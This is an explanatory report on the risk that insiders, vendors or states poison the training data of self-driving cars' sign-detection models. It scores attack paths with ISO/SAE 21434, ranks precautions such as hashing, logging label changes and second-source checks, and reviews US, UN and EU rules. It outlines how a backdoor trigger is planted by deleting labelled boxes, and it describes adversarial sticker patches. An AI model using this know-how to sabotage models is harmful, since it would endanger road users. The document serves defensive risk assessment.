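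The passage on training data covers robotaxis but not most consumer cars. The automated driving systems that the rule restricts are generally those at levels 3 to 5, so these restrictions don't apply to level 2 driver assistance. In 2024 the Bureau considered including driver assistance, but it narrowed the rule after public comments. The rule's restrictions on communications equipment do apply to cars with driver assistance.

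None of this shows that a state has tried to poison a car's training data. One commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that many of the risks are "forward-looking" but replied that a state might still decide the strategic benefit was worth it.

### Would poisoning suit a state?

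States have shown the patience that poisoning requires. The rule cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into the networks of critical US infrastructure and positioned itself to disrupt them later. It also cites the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence hid malware in a software update that affected more than 18,000 users. As in poisoning, the attackers in both operations prepared long before they might need the access, and the SolarWinds attackers also worked through a trusted supplier.

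An intruder in a network, however, can check that his access still works and choose when to use it. The scenario in the rule is that many cars fail together and block important roads. Remote access suits this well because one command can reach thousands of cars, whereas a state relying on a backdoor would have to get triggers onto the roads in time.

Carmakers are also building more remote access into their cars. Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* that China will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous monitoring, data recording and remote management. A state with power over the manufacturer may be able to use those functions without altering the training data. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Chinese rules also require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before fixing them,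 which could give the state other ways to get into the cars' systems.

But a state can both buy remote access and poison data, so poisoning is worthwhile if it adds more expected value than it costs. Suppose that disabling many cars in a crisis would be worth $10 billion to a state, that remote access has a 20% chance of achieving this, and that poisoning independently has a 0.1% chance. Poisoning adds value only if remote access fails, so the expected value it adds is 0.8 × 0.001 × $10 billion, or $8 million.

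If poisoning gains a state $8 million, costs $1 million and carries a 1% chance of being caught and losing $1 billion through sanctions or retaliation, the expected payoff is 8 − 1 − 10 = −$3 million. If the chance of being caught is 0.5%, the payoff rises to +$2 million. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why secrecy could determine whether poisoning pays for a state, when it could not for the administrator.

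Being caught matters less to a state once a war has begun, but a state that waits until then has no time to get altered data into a release. It therefore has to plant the backdoor in peacetime, when discovery would do it the most harm, and hope that retraining does not remove the backdoor before the crisis.

### What the restrictions leave open

The US restrictions could make poisoning relatively more attractive by closing off easier routes. They cover Chinese and Russian software from model year 2027 and communications hardware from model year 2030, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The restrictions also bar Chinese and Russian manufacturers from running robotaxi services in the US with the vehicles they cover, according to the bureau's compliance guide.

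The rule is already affecting sales. Polestar, owned by the Chinese company Geely, is the first brand it has shut out, while Volvo, also owned by Geely, has escaped a similar ban (Power Progress, *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule*, 2026). Ford asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026) because the car's software is installed in China (Bea, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*, 2026). Proposed legislation would add limits on Chinese ownership of carmakers (Yu, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, 2026).

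These measures cover who owns a carmaker and who supplies its software and communications hardware, so they are less clearly suited to stopping someone who changes labels. The boxes a foreign annotation vendor draws around stop signs are neither hardware nor software in the ordinary sense, though a regulator could argue that labelling is part of developing the software. The rule also does not treat a company as foreign-controlled solely because of its employees' or contractors' nationality, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*. That is reasonable, since nationality is poor evidence of disloyalty, but it leaves the rule without a check on insiders. A state that lost its access through suppliers could still try to recruit the administrator of an American vendor's labelling software.

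## How to rate the risk and choose precautions

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, sets out how to rate a threat to a vehicle. Analysts begin with something that needs protecting, such as the stop sign detector, and work out what damage tampering with it would cause. They rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Then they list the ways an attacker could cause that damage and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. They combine the damage and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it.

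The damage to consider is mainly damage to road users. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) explains that this focus should help different companies reach similar results, though a company can also consider damage to other stakeholders, including itself.

Companies can choose how they rate feasibility. One of the standard's three example methods awards points for the effort an attack takes:

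| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

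A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) list the same points and bands, but *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives an attack that takes up to six months 10 points instead of 17.

### Four ways to make a car miss the sign

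If a consumer car runs a marked stop sign and kills someone in the junction, the damage is severe whichever path the attacker took. The standard's example matrix gives severe damage a risk value of 5 if feasibility is high, 4 if medium, 3 if low and 2 if very low.

The scores below are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones. Elapsed time covers the attacker's work but not the wait for the developer to train and release a model.

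| | Roadside patch | Outsider's altered public data | Vendor annotator | Internal data engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 17 | 19 | 4 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **40** | **35** | **15** |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | Very low | Medium |
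| Risk value | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An attacker using a patch follows a published method, prints stickers and tests them on a rented car. This should take no more than a month and requires some skill in machine learning but no confidential information. Anyone can reach a stop sign, but the attacker would prefer not to be seen there, which adds one point.

The outsider has to find out which public data the developer uses, if any, and then get doctored data into it. Feasibility would still be very low even if an analyst took 15 points off this total.

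An annotator would have to delete many boxes for the attack to work. One who labels 0.1% of the data, with no say in which clips arrive, would receive 50 marked clips only if an accomplice staged 50,000, which would take well over six months. Deleting one box takes seconds and almost no skill, so an analyst who scored only that step might award 4 points and wrongly call the attack highly feasible.

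The data engineer can find and delete all 500 boxes in a few days, and a month leaves time to plan how to avoid the automatic checks. The 7 points are for knowing confidential details of how the company stores and checks its data. The administrator of a vendor's labelling software would score about the same.

Breier and Hou say that, in their experience, companies commonly act on risk values of 3 and above. Given these scores, such a company would act on the risks from the patch and the data engineer, and accept those from the outsider and the annotator.

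### How one score changes the answer

The most disputable score is the engineer's elapsed time. Breier and Hou say this factor covers finding a weakness and then developing and applying the attack. If applying it includes a year's wait for the release, the engineer gets 19 points instead of 4. The total rises from 15 to 30, feasibility falls to very low, and the risk value falls from 4 to 2. The company would then take no precautions, even though the engineer can delete 500 boxes in an afternoon.

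If the release comes within six months, the total is 28 and feasibility is still very low. The variant scale awards 10 points for six months, which lowers the total to 21, raises feasibility to low and makes the risk value 3. Whether the company acts would then depend on which version of the table the analyst copied.

It seems better not to add points for the wait, because the points are supposed to measure effort and waiting takes the engineer almost none. The wait does lower the chance that the attack works, but that is separate from effort.

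The engineer's 7 points for knowledge are also debatable, because the job already provides that knowledge. Without them, the total is 8, the same as the patch's, and the risk value is 5.

Other attacks on vehicles have the same problem. Breier and Hou could justify all four feasibility ratings for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car's check on its software. The rating depended on whether the attacker was the first to try it or was following a published procedure, and on how much access he had to the car. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) presents an attack on lane keeping that needs no confidential design data. It scored 13 points less than a version that needs such data, which raised its feasibility from low to high.

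A clearer table would be of limited help. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) expect experts to score the same attack differently and doubt that any counting system can fix this. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) concluded that no single value can represent the attacker's effort for machine learning in autonomous vehicles, and used four values instead.

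Changing the rating method can even reverse the order. Another example method in the standard rates feasibility only by how the attacker reaches the target, so an attack over a network rates high and a physical one very low. If an analyst counts the sticker patch as a physical attack, it becomes the least feasible path, and the outsider's public data becomes the most feasible.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, also rated poisoning as more feasible than placing a sticker on a vehicle. They rated poisoning high, citing "easy injection", and the sticker medium, because the attacker has to be nearby. In their poisoning scenario, the attacker uploads manipulated images into a training dataset. A high rating is reasonable for a dataset that accepts uploads from strangers, but there is little sign that developers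 of production vehicles train on one.

### What the points leave out

The points measure how hard an attack is, not whether anyone would want to carry it out. The engineer's path is medium whether the company has one contented data engineer or 200 facing redundancy. Leaving motive out can be reasonable, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and nobody can predict who will hold a grudge in 2036. But a company that ignores motive altogether may spend its budget on attacks that are feasible but that nobody has a reason to carry out.

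The score also doesn't measure how likely the attack is to succeed once the attacker has done the work, so the engineer's 15 points would be the same whether it succeeded nine times in ten or once in fifty. A rehearsed sticker attack works most of the time, but a backdoor may fade during training or never make it into a release.

The points also don't reflect the chance of detection. Ud din and Ahmed tested their lane-keeping attack in simulation against several intrusion detectors. The attack raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time, compared with 66–100% for conventional attacks, yet it received the same maximum risk value as four of the conventional attacks. Ud din and Ahmed propose adding measured detection rates to the calculation. A developer could measure a similar rate for poisoning by planting harmless altered labels in its own data and counting how many its staff find.

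The rating scale also doesn't account for a fault shared by a whole fleet, because it rates a thousand deaths as severe, the same as one death at a junction. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses a different system, DREAD, which includes a score for the number of users affected. The paper rates poisoning of a car's decision-making model at 3.8, compared with 2.6 for flooding the car's modem with traffic. But DREAD averages its five scores, so a high score for the number of users affected can offset a low score for how easy the attack is to carry out.

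The usual way of combining paths can hide the fleet problem. When several paths lead to the same damage, analysts normally use the easiest one. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) calls this the principle of the weakest link. Here the easiest path is the patch, so the car's overall risk value is 5 whether or not the company does anything about its data engineers.

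Breier and Hou offer a more careful test. An easy attack makes a harder one irrelevant only if it can cause all the same damage and scores no higher on any of the five factors. They designed the test for physical attacks on a car's electronics, but it works for any two scored attack paths. The patch scores no higher than the data engineer on any factor, so if the only damage considered is one car running one sign, poisoning adds nothing to the risk. But if the list of damage includes thousands of cars failing to detect pedestrians in a certain kind of jacket, the patch cannot cause that, and the company has to address the engineer's attack separately. The remedy is to list the fleet-wide fault as its own kind of damage.

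The comparison also changes for a robotaxi, because an attacker cannot rent one for private tests. If preparing a reliable patch took up to six months, the patch attack's total would rise from 8 to 21 points, and the data engineer's path would be easier. The robotaxi's map might still defeat both attacks, but the totals would reflect this only if the analyst added getting past the map as another step.

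### Precautions, in order of value for cost

NIST warns that no foolproof defence exists, partly because training datasets are too large for people to monitor and filter. A developer can still make poisoning harder, and most of the useful precautions also catch ordinary mistakes. Because such mistakes are common, these precautions can be worthwhile even if nobody ever attacks. The ranking below is a judgement that gives a lot of weight to catching mistakes.

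| Precaution | Path it mainly closes | What it misses | Ordinary errors it also catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where data came from | Outsider's altered public data | Staged scenes; edits by authorised staff | Corrupt files; batches from a faulty camera |
| Restrict and log label changes | Data engineer; software administrator | Collusion; many small edits | Accidental deletions; export faults |
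| Check labels against a second source | Annotator; data engineer | Poisoning with correct labels | Missing and misplaced boxes |
| Test on independently collected data | Data engineer, if the same edits reached the old test set | Triggers nobody thought to test | Weakness on worn or defaced signs |
| Check pretrained models | An outsider's doctored copy of a model | Faults in the publisher's original | Wrong or damaged versions |
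| Keep old versions of the data | None directly | Anything nobody suspects | Errors that appeared between two releases |

None of the six precautions stops the roadside patch, which involves no training data. The developer has to defend against it through the detector, the other sensors and the map.

**Recorded origin.** The developer records which car, dataset or vendor supplied each clip, along with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher of a public dataset posts its hashes somewhere separate from the data, a doctored copy will not match them. An engineer who finds a bad clip can also use the record to look up everything else from the same source. A company that promises not to link clips to cars, as Tesla does, could still record the date, region and batch.

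**Restricted label changes.** A second person should have to approve any bulk deletion of labels and any change to the export code or the annotators' instructions. The log should be stored where the person making the change cannot edit it. If the data engineer needs an accomplice, the window of opportunity goes from easy to difficult, which raises the total from 15 to 24. Feasibility then falls to low and the risk value to 3. The engineer could try to avoid this review by deleting ten boxes at a time, so the software should also count deletions over several months.

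**Second-source checks.** The developer runs a different labeller over the finished dataset and looks at where the two sets of labels disagree. Suppose there are 50,000 clips of ordinary stop signs and 500 clips of stop signs with a yellow square, from which someone has deleted the boxes around the signs. If the second labeller disagrees with 1% of the ordinary labels and finds nearly all the missing boxes, it flags about 1,000 clips. A reviewer spending a minute on each could look at them all in about 17 hours, and half would show a yellow square. A random audit of 1,000 clips would include about ten of the altered clips on average.

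The check should use the exact files that go into training, because an administrator could otherwise delete the boxes after the check. The second labeller should also have no connection to the first, or both might miss the sign.

**Independent tests.** A separate team collects and labels the test recordings, so that nobody can edit both the training labels and the test labels. Ordinary recordings will probably not contain the trigger, so the team should also record signs with assorted stickers on them. If one sticker in 100 set off the backdoor, 300 randomly chosen stickers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. An untampered detector might also fail on some of them, which the developer would want to know anyway. Independent tests cost more than the first three precautions because people have to collect new recordings.

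**Pretrained models.** Every developer should download models from their original publisher and compare the hashes, which takes minutes. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. Checking the published model itself for a backdoor is much harder without its training data, though testing it on marked signs before adapting it may help a little. This precaution ranks low because a thorough check for backdoors takes a lot of work and is unreliable. It ranks even lower for a company that builds all its models itself.

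**Stored versions.** Old versions come last because they don't prevent an attack, but investigators need them to trace deleted boxes, and the developer can retrain from a version that predates the tampering. The developer can save a full set of labels for each version without copying every recording again. If the labels for one frame take up a kilobyte, a full set for 10 million frames is 10 gigabytes, and 100 versions would fit on one ordinary hard disk.

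### What the rules require

In many countries, a carmaker needs official permission, called type approval, to sell a model. To get it under UN Regulation 155, the carmaker must have a system for managing cybersecurity and a risk assessment of the vehicle. The regulation's list of threats that manufacturers must consider includes stolen cryptographic keys and test ports left open after development, according to Breier and Hou. The regulation has no specific rules for training data, but a manufacturer whose cars depend on trained models could hardly justify leaving that data out of its risk assessment. The manufacturer must also manage risks from its suppliers, which should include an annotation vendor.

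Companies commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155, though the regulation does not require it. The United States does not use type approval or apply Regulation 155, so a robotaxi company that operates only in American cities does not have to comply with the regulation.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a voluntary specification from 2024 on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of a dataset, from deciding what it should contain to checking and maintaining it. Pavlitska and colleagues found it the most comprehensive of the standards they compared on the risks of machine learning, and note that it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. It addresses safety rather than security, so a developer could probably follow it closely without ever looking for sabotage, though the checks it calls for should still find some missing boxes.

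The EU AI Act has the most direct wording on data poisoning. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and against tampering with pretrained components.

Neither article applies directly to type-approved vehicles, although Pavlitska and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example of a high-risk use under the Act. Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law from almost all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including these two. Instead, the European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the vehicle-approval law. Those rules could therefore later require carmakers to guard against poisoning.

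### What ENISA recommended, and what followed

In a 2021 report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a second EU body, Dede and colleagues recommended that developers check models and data for tampering throughout a system's life, not just once before release. They also recommended security policies that cover every company in the supply chain, plans and practice exercises for responding to attacks, and teams that combine experts in cars, machine learning and security.

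The rules have changed since then. ISO/SAE 21434 came out later the same year, and since July 2024 Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars sold in the EU. Another specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is close to publication. According to Breier and Hou, it will let a company set a target for how feasible an attack may still be once protections are in place. For the data engineer, the target could be "low or below", which the two-person rule would just meet.

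There is much less evidence that companies check their data as Dede and colleagues recommended. In a small set of interviews published in 2025, Saeeda and colleagues still found poor logging of label changes. A company could meet the general requirements for managing cybersecurity without recording who deleted a bounding box.
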